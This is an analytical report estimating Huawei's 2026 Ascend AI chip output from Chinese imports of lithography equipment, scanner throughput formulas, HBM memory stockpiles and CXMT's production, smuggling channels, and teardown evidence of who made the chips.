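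Purchases have since slowed. China's share of ASML's revenue was 33% in 2025, and ASML expects about 20% for 2026, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). The share had fallen to about 14% by the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026). These percentages are easy to misuse because some articles give China's share of all revenue and others give its share of machine sales, which excludes servicing. ASML earned €32.7 billion in 2025, including €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades, so a 33% share would be €10.8 billion of all revenue but €8.1 billion of machine sales.

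Customs data have a different weakness. They record where a machine was shipped from but not which company made it. In 2025 China imported about $2 billion of chipmaking equipment directly from the United States, $5.7 billion from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, a total of $11.1 billion, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Yet TrendForce reports that the three American toolmakers alone had nearly $19 billion of revenue from China that fiscal year. Some of the difference is probably servicing, and some is machines shipped from other countries. An analyst who looked only at direct imports from the United States would miss almost nine tenths of the American firms' business in China.

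Customs data still help estimate when and where fabs add capacity. Fabs receive equipment 6 to 18 months before they produce chips with it, according to SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026), so the record purchases of 2024 should have turned into capacity between mid-2024 and mid-2026. China's imports of wafer-processing equipment were 13% lower in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier, which suggests that capacity will grow more slowly after that. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found that imports increasingly go to Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. SMIC has fabs in all three places, and the Huawei-linked fabs are in Guangdong, so the destination can narrow down the possible buyers but can't confirm which one bought the equipment.

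### From scanners to wafers

To turn a number of scanners into a number of wafers, an analyst divides the exposures the machines can make by the exposures each wafer needs:

wafer starts per month = M × R × H ÷ E

M is the number of machines, R is how many wafers each machine exposes per hour, H is how many hours each machine works per month, and E is the number of exposures per wafer.

ASML's NXT:2100i, an immersion scanner that China can no longer buy, exposes 295 wafers per hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. A conference report on SemiWiki gives 275 for an earlier generation, which is closer to what Chinese fabs own. For working hours, ASML's *DUV lithography systems* puts the output of its newest machines at more than 6,000 wafers a day. At 295 an hour that takes about 20 hours, or 610 hours a month. The number of exposures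 is the hardest input to find. Tom's Hardware gives up to 34 patterning steps for a 7 nm process without EUV, and nine with it. For one machine:

1 × 275 × 610 ÷ 34 ≈ 4,900 wafers a month

The fab needs the 34 steps because it does not use EUV. An immersion scanner can print 28 nm-class features in a single exposure. For anything finer, the fab prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating the process gives four times as many lines at a quarter of the spacing. Ahmad and Wagner infer that, for the Kirin 9030, SMIC printed lines 128 nm apart and turned them into transistor fins 32 nm apart.

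This part needs only one exposure, but the lines it produces are continuous, and the fab has to cut them wherever the circuit needs a gap. When the gaps are close together, one mask cannot hold all the cuts. A SemiWiki post about SMIC's process estimates one exposure for the lines and three for the cuts in each of the two lowest wiring layers. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred's analysis of an SMIC patent, estimates up to five masks for one such layer. Martin van den Brink, then president of ASML, which sells EUV machines, had earlier warned that some 7 nm layers could need 13 passes without EUV, far more than either estimate (eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*).

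An EUV scanner is slower per exposure than the immersion scanner, at about 195 wafers an hour for a recent model. But with nine exposures per wafer and the same working hours, it could handle 13,200 wafers a month, 2.7 times as many.

Other counts of the exposures differ. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison that found 19 masks for SMIC's multi-patterned layers, from the transistors up to the second metal layer, against about 10 for a TSMC process with EUV. The count of 34 exposures may also be incomplete, because a chip has many more than nine patterned layers. The counts of nine and 34 probably cover only the finest layers, and some of the others also need an immersion scanner. The table therefore includes a pessimistic case, with an illustrative 50 exposures and machines that achieve half the output assumed above.

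| Case | Wafers a month per scanner | Scanners for 20,000 wafers | Scanners for 50,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 exposures | 8,800 | 2 | 6 |
| 34 exposures | 4,900 | 4 | 10 |
| 50 exposures, half the output | 1,700 | 12 | 30 |

The last two columns are roughly the low and high estimates of China's advanced capacity. They differ by six scanners in the middle case and by 18 in the pessimistic one. ASML sells about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year, so China's 70% share in 2024 comes to roughly 90 machines. National sales figures are too coarse to resolve a difference of six or even 18 machines.

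If all 90 machines went to 7 nm-class production, they could process about 440,000 wafers a month in the middle case and 150,000 in the pessimistic one. Nobody thinks SMIC has close to that capacity, so most of the machines must be making memory or older kinds of chip. CXMT alone is heading for around 350,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026, and its memory also needs multi-patterning on immersion scanners.

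The formula would be much more useful for a single fab, but applying it there requires knowing which machines the fab has. Toolmakers know who bought their machines, and the committee obtained some of this information but published mostly totals. US export licences are a similar record. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, of which the US government approved 110 and denied 22. The committee's data did not specify the equipment, but the committee thought the approved items were very likely not advanced.

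### Huawei's own fabs

Huawei-linked fabs account for the largest group of equipment purchases without a known output. Patel and colleagues quote their firm's earlier report, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), which put these fabs' equipment spending at $7.3 billion in 2024, 27% more than in 2023. That spending, up from almost nothing in 2022, made Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer of wafer-processing equipment. The 2024 figure was partly a forecast because the report came out in October of that year.

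The spending is about 15% of the $49.5 billion that the industry association SEMI says China spent on such equipment in 2024. It is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that Huawei had bought over $9 billion of tools for its fabs and for reverse engineering. Growth of 27% implies spending of about $5.7 billion in 2023, so 2023 and 2024 alone would total $13 billion. The two figures may cover different sets of companies.

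Deciding which companies belong to Huawei is a large part of the problem. According to the Select Committee, one investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen holds the chipmakers SwaySure, PST and PXW and the toolmaker SiCarrier. SwaySure makes memory, while PXW concentrates on advanced logic chips. Huawei does not formally own any of the four, but the committee considers the fabs part of Huawei's network. SwaySure, PST and a fourth chipmaker, SiEn, were each among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five foreign toolmakers between 2022 and 2024.

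SiCarrier is meant to replace those toolmakers. At a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, it showed about 30 machines for depositing, etching, measuring and testing, and by September it had reportedly taken more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) in orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Some of the foreign machines the group bought have probably gone to SiCarrier's engineers to take apart and copy, and these will never process a wafer for sale.

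In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three new plants in the Guanlan district of Shenzhen, which it linked to Huawei, SiCarrier and SwaySure. Patel and colleagues also describe very large clean rooms under construction. Satellite images can show when a building went up and how much floor space it has, but not whether the clean room is full of machines or whether those machines make logic chips or memory. A large building is therefore good evidence of intent, but it doesn't provide a value for W in the wafer formula.

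The network probably added few Ascend chips up to 2026, but it matters more for later years. If a tenth of the roughly 90 immersion scanners from 2024 are in these fabs and work at the middle rate in the table, they could process about 44,000 wafers a month, nearly doubling the higher estimate of SMIC's capacity. The one-tenth share is only an example, but a small diversion of machines would be enough to invalidate a model that covers only SMIC.

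### Packaging machines

Equipment sales can also give early warning of new packaging capacity. Hybrid bonders, for example, join two pieces of silicon copper to copper, without the solder bumps that older methods use. Besi, a listed Dutch company, is a leading supplier, so a jump in its revenue from China could mean that Chinese firms are preparing to stack dies in volume.

The signal would be more useful for tracking future Ascends than present ones, because the 910C and 950 have their dies side by side and Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend with vertically stacked logic until 2030. Besi also sells simpler machines for attaching dies in all kinds of electronics, so its total revenue from China could rise because of demand for chips in cars or phones. A count of hybrid bonders by customer would be far better evidence.

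The same problem affects the packaging signal that SemiAnalysis found in the customs data for April 2026. China's imports of wire bonders and inspection tools were picking up, which the firm took as a possible sign of investment in packaging. Wire bonders connect ordinary chips to their packages with thin metal wires. AI chips with HBM need thousands of much denser connections, so a rise in wire bonder imports does not show that China is making more Ascends.

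### Idle, shared and hidden machines

Many of the machines in the sales records are not making advanced chips, and some are idle. Chinese firms buy equipment early because they know new export controls are coming. Patel and colleagues explain that Japan and the Netherlands often match American controls six months late or not at all, which gives the firms time to order years' worth of equipment. A machine bought in 2024 may still be in its crate, or may be waiting for other equipment that the fab couldn't get.

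Working machines can also switch between old and new processes. The Dutch government stopped sales of ASML's best immersion scanners to China in late 2023, and Chinese orders for two of those models fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled in 2024. The buyers said they wanted it for less advanced chips, but it can also make 7 nm-class chips, though more slowly and with lower yields. Sales records don't show whether an NXT:1980i is used for car chips or Ascend dies.

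Some machines are used by a firm other than the buyer. They still appear in China's national total, but an analyst who adds up purchases by fab will assign them to the wrong fab. The committee found that Lam may have moved about $900 million of sales away from restricted Chinese firms between 2023 and 2024, while gaining about $2 billion from newer firms that filled the same role. The United States restricted many of those newer firms only in December 2024. The committee did not allege that any toolmaker broke the law. Patel and colleagues mention a possible diversion of more than $30 billion of imported equipment, without giving details.

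Even when a scanner is known to be installed, its speed is uncertain. Export rules bar ASML from raising the throughput of scanners installed in China by more than 1%, but according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*, fabs have spent two years upgrading them through secondary channels. If those upgrades work, the fabs can process more wafers with the same number of scanners.

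Equipment purchases can provide an upper bound on production if the list of machines is complete and the analyst assumes the fastest plausible speed. They can't provide a lower bound, because every machine could in principle be idle or making something else. For scanners the list is nearly complete, since ASML has an estimated 98.7% of the immersion market. But the upper bound is so high that it excludes almost no estimate in the debate. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 to 60,000 wafers is well below it and relies on judgements about which machines are installed and what they make.

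### Chinese-made tools

For most other kinds of equipment, foreign sales no longer cover enough of the market to give an upper bound. Domestic tools made up 35% of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware, citing China's semiconductor industry association. Their share was above 40% in etching and deposition, and 25% in measurement. Since the end of 2025, fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. American Affairs published a forecast that by 2028 every new Chinese fab could probably meet this requirement without government support.

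Total equipment purchases can rise while imports fall if the domestic share grows. Suppose that Chinese fabs bought 100 units of equipment in 2025, of which 65 were foreign. If imports fall by 13%, as they did in early 2026, fabs buy about 57 foreign units. If domestic tools then make up half of all purchases, the total is about 113, up 13%. An analyst who looked only at imports would report a 13% decline. The domestic share for 2026 may be lower than half, because the new rule covers only added capacity, but total purchases would still rise with any share above about 43%.

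Domestic suppliers lag in lithography, where their machines made up 18% of purchases, mostly for older processes and packaging. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company, which Reuters identified as Shanghai Aishengna, was building immersion scanners. The company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had been delivered, but that fabs will initially use them for testing rather than volume production.

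The capacity these scanners add in China depends almost entirely on their speed, which the company has not disclosed. Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* argues that a first machine probably processes only a handful of wafers an hour, because at higher speeds bubbles and stray droplets spoil the alignment that multi-patterning depends on. A scanner needs to process about 100 an hour to be commercially viable. With 34 exposures per wafer and the working hours used above, 20 machines could process 36,000 wafers a month at 100 wafers an hour, but only 1,800 at five an hour, which is too few to affect any estimate of Ascend production.

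The slow speed looks more likely for the next few years. The design resembles an ASML model from 2008, and many critical parts still come from Japan. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that a commercially viable Chinese scanner for 7 nm would arrive between 2032 and 2038. Until then, foreign sales should cover nearly all the scanners that matter, though they cover less and less of a fab's other equipment.

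New controls could make the sales records less useful before Chinese competition does. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban the sale and servicing of immersion scanners for leading Chinese chipmakers and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. It cleared a House committee in April 2026 but had not reached a floor vote by the summer. If it becomes law and the two countries follow, ASML's revenue from China will no longer indicate China's capacity. Chipmakers would keep their existing machines running with unofficial parts and repairs, and the machines' output would depend on how well those worked.

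Supplies that fabs use up would then be a better guide to production than machines. Every exposure needs a fresh coat of photoresist, the light-sensitive film that takes the pattern, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion resist. Imports of that resist should rise and fall with the number of exposures, so idle scanners would not inflate the estimate. But fabs can stockpile resist too, and memory makers use the same material, so an analyst would still have to estimate how much of it went into logic chips.

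## Evidence from memory supply

Wafer and equipment estimates usually allow for far more logic dies than Huawei seems to turn into finished chips, a gap usually explained by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. Until Chinese firms can make HBM in volume, Huawei has to get most of its supply from abroad, and foreign sales leave more traces than SMIC's output does.

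### The bottleneck rule

A packaging firm needs a full set of logic dies and a full set of memory stacks for every chip, so the part that runs out first sets the limit:

finished chips = P × min(G ÷ d, S ÷ s)

P is the packaging yield, G is the number of good logic dies and d is the number of dies per chip. S is the number of memory stacks and s is the number of stacks per chip. "Min" means the smaller of the two results.

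Each 910C uses two dies and eight 16 GB memory stacks. Grunewald's figure of ten million dies for 2026 would be enough for five million 910Cs, which would need 40 million stacks. If Huawei had only 4.8 million stacks, it could assemble 600,000 chips, of which 480,000 would work at an 80% packaging yield. Another 800,000 stacks would then add 80,000 working chips, but doubling SMIC's output would add none. Even the low estimate of SMIC's capacity leaves enough dies for about 1.5 million 910Cs, so the dispute over wafers doesn't change the result in this example.

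Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that memory had become the limit on production of Huawei's Ascend chips. They expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 Ascends that year, although it had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC and SMIC was making more. They also pointed out that in trade talks China had asked the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but had not asked for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

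Prices in late 2026 suggest that the shortage has continued. According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), a broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Memory has become more expensive everywhere, but Chinese buyers would hardly pay that much if they had more HBM than they could pair with logic dies.

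### The foreign stockpile

The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks to China, including seven million in the month between those dates. Other suppliers and routes bring their total to 13 million. They divide this by eight, the number of stacks in each 910C, to get 1.6 million 910Cs, assuming that no package fails and no other company takes any of the memory.

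Epoch AI makes both corrections. It assumes Huawei got 80% of the stacks, then subtracts those that went into Ascends in late 2024 and 2025. The 910B has 64 GB of memory, or four stacks.

| Step | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks in China | 13.0 million |
| × 80% for Huawei | 10.4 million |
| 300,000 910Bs × 4 stacks | 1.2 million |
| 610,000 910Cs × 8 stacks | 4.9 million |
| Stacks in those finished chips | 6.1 million |
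| ÷ 80% packaging yield | 7.6 million used |
| 10.4 million − 7.6 million | 2.8 million left |

Dividing by 80% adds the stacks Huawei lost in failed packages. The same losses apply to the remaining memory, so 2.8 million stacks are enough for 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 80% = 280,000 more 910Cs.

This result is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to every assumption. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

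| Assumption | 910Cs left for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figures | 280,000 |
| Huawei got 70% of the stacks | 150,000 |
| Huawei got 90% of the stacks | 410,000 |
| Packaging yield of 75% | 215,000 |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 410,000 |
| All Ascends from 2024 and 2025 used this memory | 57,000 |

The last row uses the production figures of Patel and colleagues, who put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch subtracts only about 110,000 chips for 2024, which is right if Chinese firms bought the 13 million stacks in the last months of that year, as Epoch assumes. But Patel and colleagues describe the 13 million as everything China had procured, so Huawei may have used some of them earlier. If so, few stacks were left by the end of 2025, when Patel and colleagues expected China to run out.

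Chinese firms were buying HBM well before December. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, according to a Reuters report cited by Asia Times. Epoch AI estimates the world HBM market in those six months at $6 billion. Assuming Samsung had 40% of that market and charged $15 per GB, China bought about three million stacks from it in that period. Huawei could have used many of those stacks in its 2024 chips, so the true remainder could be well below 280,000.

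The size of the stockpile is better supported than estimates of how much of it remained. Epoch AI separately estimates how much HBM Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the world's supply went to none of the four. At Epoch's market estimate of $7.5 billion for the quarter, that is $2.9 billion of memory, enough for about 12 million stacks of 16 GB at $15 per GB. This remainder also includes memory used by other chip designers, unsold stock and errors in the model, so we cannot use it to confirm a figure of 13 million stacks. It is, however, easily large enough to include the seven million stacks that Samsung reportedly sold in December.

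### How much HBM CXMT can make

After the stockpile, the main legal source is CXMT. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about two million stacks in 2026, while Grunewald's median forecast is seven million. The table shows how many chips each figure would supply, assuming a packaging yield of 80%.

| CXMT's stacks in 2026 | All used for 910Cs | Huawei's 75%, used for 910Cs | Huawei's 75%, used for 950DTs |
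|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 200,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| 7 million | 700,000 | 525,000 | 1,050,000 |

The last column is twice as high as the one before because a 950DT has only four stacks. Those stacks are larger, at 24 GB each in the 96 GB version of the chip, so a forecast in stacks is hard to interpret without their capacity. Patel and colleagues estimate that the two million stacks are enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The lower figure is two million divided by the eight stacks in each 910C, with no allowance for packaging losses.

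Epoch AI starts one step earlier, with the wafers that CXMT uses for HBM, and takes its estimates from *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). Wang, Xie and Patel estimate that only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Most of the other wafers become ordinary DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones.

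Epoch treats 30,000 HBM wafers a month as the rate CXMT reaches only in December 2026, and it applies a five-month lag between memory wafer and finished chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore use wafers from about August 2025 to July 2026, when CXMT was still early in its production increase. According to Epoch, these two adjustments together reduce Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what a full year at 30,000 a month would support. That is equivalent to about 90,000 wafers instead of 360,000. A steady monthly increase from 5,000 to 30,000 gives a similar result, between 86,000 and 111,000 wafers depending on how many CXMT started in late 2025.

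The next step is to convert the number of wafers into a number of memory stacks. Wang and colleagues model a yield of 35% for the memory dies and 70% for stacking them, or about 25% overall. The number of dies per wafer is not public, so the example below assumes 500, which is about right for a die of 125 mm².

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| HBM wafers, August 2025 to July 2026 | 90,000 |
| × 500 dies per wafer | 45 million dies |
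| × 35% die yield | 15.8 million good dies |
| ÷ 8 dies per stack | 1.97 million stacks |
| × 70% stacking yield | 1.38 million good stacks |
| × 75% for Huawei | 1.03 million |
| + XMC's output | 1.17 million |
| ÷ 4 stacks per 950DT × 80% packaging yield | 234,000 chips |

Epoch assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. The calculated chip count is close to Epoch's own median of 240,000, but this is not independent support because the count depends on a guess for the number of dies per wafer. At 400 dies per wafer, it would be about 187,000 chips.

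On the path that Wang and colleagues describe, CXMT starts about 210,000 HBM wafers during 2026, enough for 3.2 million stacks at a 25% yield. Grunewald's seven million stacks would require a 53% yield, even if every wafer were made into stacks before the end of the year. SK Hynix, the market leader, gets about 70% for HBM3E.

The other way to reach seven million stacks a year is to use more wafers. In May 2026, Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* relayed a Korean report that CXMT was converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM. A fifth of CXMT's capacity would be 53,000 to 70,000 wafers a month, more than enough for seven million stacks a year even at the poor yield. Wang and colleagues put the share at under 9% by the end of 2026. They note that ordinary memory earns CXMT higher margins and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer, so the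 company has little commercial reason to convert faster. Its share prospectus does not mention HBM.

News from the second half of 2026 favours the low figure. According to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, industry insiders told ZDNet Korea that CXMT was still testing HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, and would probably not mass-produce it that year. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, at yields of 20% to 30%. With a five-month lag, that memory could not reach finished chips before spring 2027. The Investor also expects the expansion in 2027, after T-Head and Cambricon have tested the memory. In November, Downing wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that no Chinese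 company was making HBM in volume yet.

Seven million stacks in 2026 therefore looks very unlikely, and even Epoch's 240,000 chips may be too many. The reports are not conclusive, because most cover standard HBM3 and HBM3E. Wang and colleagues believe CXMT and Huawei will have a custom design, which journalists who follow the standard products could miss.

This uncertainty has a limited effect on the 2026 total. Epoch's estimate would fall by 16% if CXMT and XMC supplied nothing. The effect would be much larger in 2027. The same straight-line method gives about 385,000 wafers for that year's chips, roughly four times as many as in 2026, and no foreign stockpile would be left to make up for a delay.

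### Epoch's count for 2026

Epoch AI assigns each source of memory to the chip that can use it. The leftover Samsung stacks are mostly HBM2E, an older generation that suits the 910C but is too small and too slow for the 950DT.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, helped by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
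| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

The 430,000 figure adds 150,000 chips to the 280,000 from the stockpile calculation. Epoch assumes that Huawei used smuggled HBM in some of its 910Cs in 2025, which left enough stockpiled HBM for the additional 150,000. The figure therefore depends on a smuggling estimate, even though the chips it counts are supposed to contain only stockpiled memory.

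The estimate of 240,000 chips depends on which version of the 950DT Huawei makes. Huawei lists a 96 GB version and a 144 GB version, and Epoch assumes it will make the 96 GB one in 2026. That version probably has four shorter stacks of eight dies each, since a 144 GB chip with one faulty stack would have 108 GB and run more slowly. CXMT is more likely to be able to make the shorter stacks. The same amount of memory would supply 160,000 chips of the 144 GB version.

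Epoch took half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, from a Tom's Hardware report of how many Huawei planned to ship, not from a calculation of memory supply. The total agrees with the Wall Street Journal's figure for Huawei's expected shipments, but both reports may reflect the same company plan, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

### Chips that do without HBM

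HBM supply does not limit production of a chip that needs no HBM. Huawei would still need other memory, but the 950PR's memory is probably similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Allowing for packaging losses, 750,000 chips with 128 GB each need about 120 million GB. If a wafer of ordinary memory holds three times as many GB as one of CXMT's HBM wafers, that takes about 9,000 wafers a month, or 3% of CXMT's capacity.

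The ceiling then depends on the supply of logic dies and on packaging capacity. There would be enough dies for roughly four to twelve million 950s a year before packaging losses. A government could therefore hide a large number of AI chips without buying any HBM, and monitors who tracked only HBM would miss them.

The drawback is that the 950PR's memory is only half as fast as the 910C's. Patel and colleagues dismissed this kind of memory in 2025 as unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI points out that answering a query takes two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole query at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. In the second, decode, it writes the answer piece by piece and has to read the model's weights again for each piece. Slow memory matters much less for prefill, which Huawei designed the 950PR to do. A data centre could use 950PRs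 for prefill and keep its HBM chips for decode, so the 950PRs would add useful capacity but could not fully replace the HBM chips.

Epoch's evidence that the 950PR lacks HBM is indirect. The chip went into volume production in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM. A purported photograph also shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. The memory's speed of 1.6 terabytes a second does not rule out HBM, because four of the 910C's stacks would provide the same. But if each 950PR had four HBM stacks, 750,000 of them would need 3.75 million, nearly three times CXMT's output in the worked example. Either Epoch is right that the chip lacks HBM, or Huawei has a large source of HBM that Epoch's model does not include, or far fewer 950PRs exist than Huawei planned.

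### Smuggled memory

US rules ban the sale of separate HBM stacks to China, but whether they restrict a package with a processor and memory depends on the processor's performance. SemiWiki's *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?* quotes SemiAnalysis's 2025 allegation that CoAsia and Faraday used this gap. CoAsia, Samsung's sole HBM distributor in Greater China, reportedly shipped HBM2E to Faraday, which designs chips for other companies. Faraday had a contractor package the memory with a cheap logic die and sent the packages to China, where buyers could melt the solder and recover the memory.

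Both firms publish their revenue every month, and Epoch AI uses those figures to estimate the flow. It treats revenue above each firm's normal level as sales of restricted HBM, divides by an assumed price of $15 per GB to get the amount of memory, and assumes that 80% of it went to Huawei. By the same calculation in reverse, the 80,000 950DTs in the 2026 total correspond to 12 million GB and about $180 million of excess revenue. The 150,000 910Cs from 2025 correspond to about $450 million.

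Epoch calls the estimate "highly speculative" and says it should be treated as a scenario. One reason for caution is that revenue can rise without any smuggling. CXMT's average selling price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters up to early 2026, according to Wang and colleagues, so it more than quadrupled. CXMT's prices were close to Samsung's, so a distributor that sold the same amount of legal memory as before could have reported a large jump in revenue.

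The price per GB is also uncertain. For 2025, $15 looks reasonable, since it puts a 24 GB stack at $360 and the broker in Shenzhen remembered paying several hundred dollars. A price of $4,000 for a stack of 24 or 36 GB works out to $110 to $170 per GB. If the two firms had charged that much throughout 2026, the same excess revenue would correspond to only 7,000 to 11,000 chips. They probably charged less than brokers do, so the true figure under Epoch's method lies between that range and the estimate at $15 per GB.

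Epoch also assumes that the smuggled stacks are HBM3 or HBM3E, which the 950DT needs, but SemiAnalysis described shipments of HBM2E. The same amount of HBM2E would be enough for 60,000 more 910Cs but no 950DTs. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that this particular trade had stopped, because the firms' revenue had returned to normal.

The method could just as well miss most of the smuggling, since other traders publish no accounts. Stan summarises The Information's report on one smuggler, whose company designs processors too slow for any data centre to want. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. The packages go to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and cars. Many memory stacks crack or warp when workshops remove them, so even a complete record of shipments would overstate the usable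 supply. The Information could not establish the scale, and its account relies heavily on anonymous dealers. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules.

Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to buy the memory themselves. That would make a count based on Huawei's own supplies less reliable in 2027, because a Chinese cloud company could buy a few thousand stacks through brokers and have them packaged with Huawei's dies without the memory appearing among Huawei's purchases.

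### Huawei's own memory

Huawei sells the 950 series with its own brands of memory, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. The 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0. Huawei has not named the manufacturer, and Downing notes that Huawei is shipping its own HBM even though no Chinese maker produces HBM in volume. Some of this memory may not be HBM in the usual sense, which Epoch suspects is true of the memory in the 950PR. CXMT or XMC may be making more memory for Huawei than outsiders have noticed, or Huawei may be using foreign dies in stacks it designed itself.

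Huawei may also have memory fabs. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) reports claims that Huawei builds and runs DRAM plants through a joint venture with SwaySure, as part of a network of at least 11 fabs. Huawei denies the claims. Epoch's model for 2026 includes no HBM from SwaySure, so any chips made with HBM from these plants would be in addition to the model's 240,000.

In November 2026, news emerged of a more ambitious Huawei design, with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce (TechNode, *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix*, 2026). Huawei will present it at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The paper's title mentions five layers joined by wafer-on-wafer hybrid bonding (Faisal, *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, 2026). This method bonds whole wafers together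 before cutting them up, so the manufacturer cannot pick out the good dies first. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked, only about a third of the stacks would have five good layers. Repair circuits could save some of the rest, but an analyst could not apply CXMT's current yields to such a product, and a conference paper does not indicate how many stacks Huawei can make.

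## Evidence from taking chips apart

Estimates based on wafers and memory depend on knowing who made the parts inside an Ascend chip. Engineers can check by buying a chip and taking it apart. Most public findings about Huawei's chips come from the Canadian firm TechInsights, and SemiAnalysis published the first report from its own teardown laboratory in June 2026.

### What a teardown can show

Engineers first count the dies and memory stacks in the package and read any markings. They then grind down or slice through a die and photograph its circuits. They also use the photographs to measure the die's area.

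Identifying the manufacturer takes finer measurements. For its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, TechInsights measured the spacing of the transistor fins, the gates and every level of wiring in a recent Kirin phone chip, and worked out which masks the fab had used. Ahmad and Wagner give two such dimensions, cell height and gate pitch, for SMIC's processes and for TSMC's N6, a refinement of its original 7 nm process, N7. Cell height is the height of the rows in which designers lay out a chip's basic circuits, and gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates.

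| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm |
| TSMC N6 | 240 nm | 57 nm |

The differences between SMIC's N+2 process and TSMC's N7 are only a few nanometres, and Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* relays a claim that N+2 closely copies N7. A photograph of the circuit layout is therefore weak evidence of who made a die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* showed photographs of a 910B. Its headline named SMIC as the maker, but the article text said only "allegedly". The photographs did show that the 910B has fewer cores than the original 910, which TSMC made.

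Memory is easier to identify because the dies often carry part numbers. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in one version of a Kirin 9030 phone. In a version with more memory, some samples had Samsung parts and others had CXMT parts, so opening only one phone would have revealed only one supplier. A CXMT package was marked as packaged in week 45 of 2025, so the phone's chip and memory could not have been put together before November. Such codes do not show when the dies were made, and a 910C packaged in late 2025 could contain logic dies from 2024.

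A teardown cannot show how many chips exist, because a chip from a production run of 10,000 looks the same as one from a run of a million.

### SMIC's process in Huawei's phones

Much of what outsiders know about SMIC's advanced processes comes from phones, which are easier to buy than AI servers. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro with an unexpected 7 nm chip, and TechInsights found that SMIC had made it, according to The Korea Times (2024). That chip, the Kirin 9000S, was the first made on SMIC's N+2 process. But a laptop Huawei released later that year used a 5 nm chip from TSMC, which Huawei had stockpiled before US restrictions cut off its supply in 2020.

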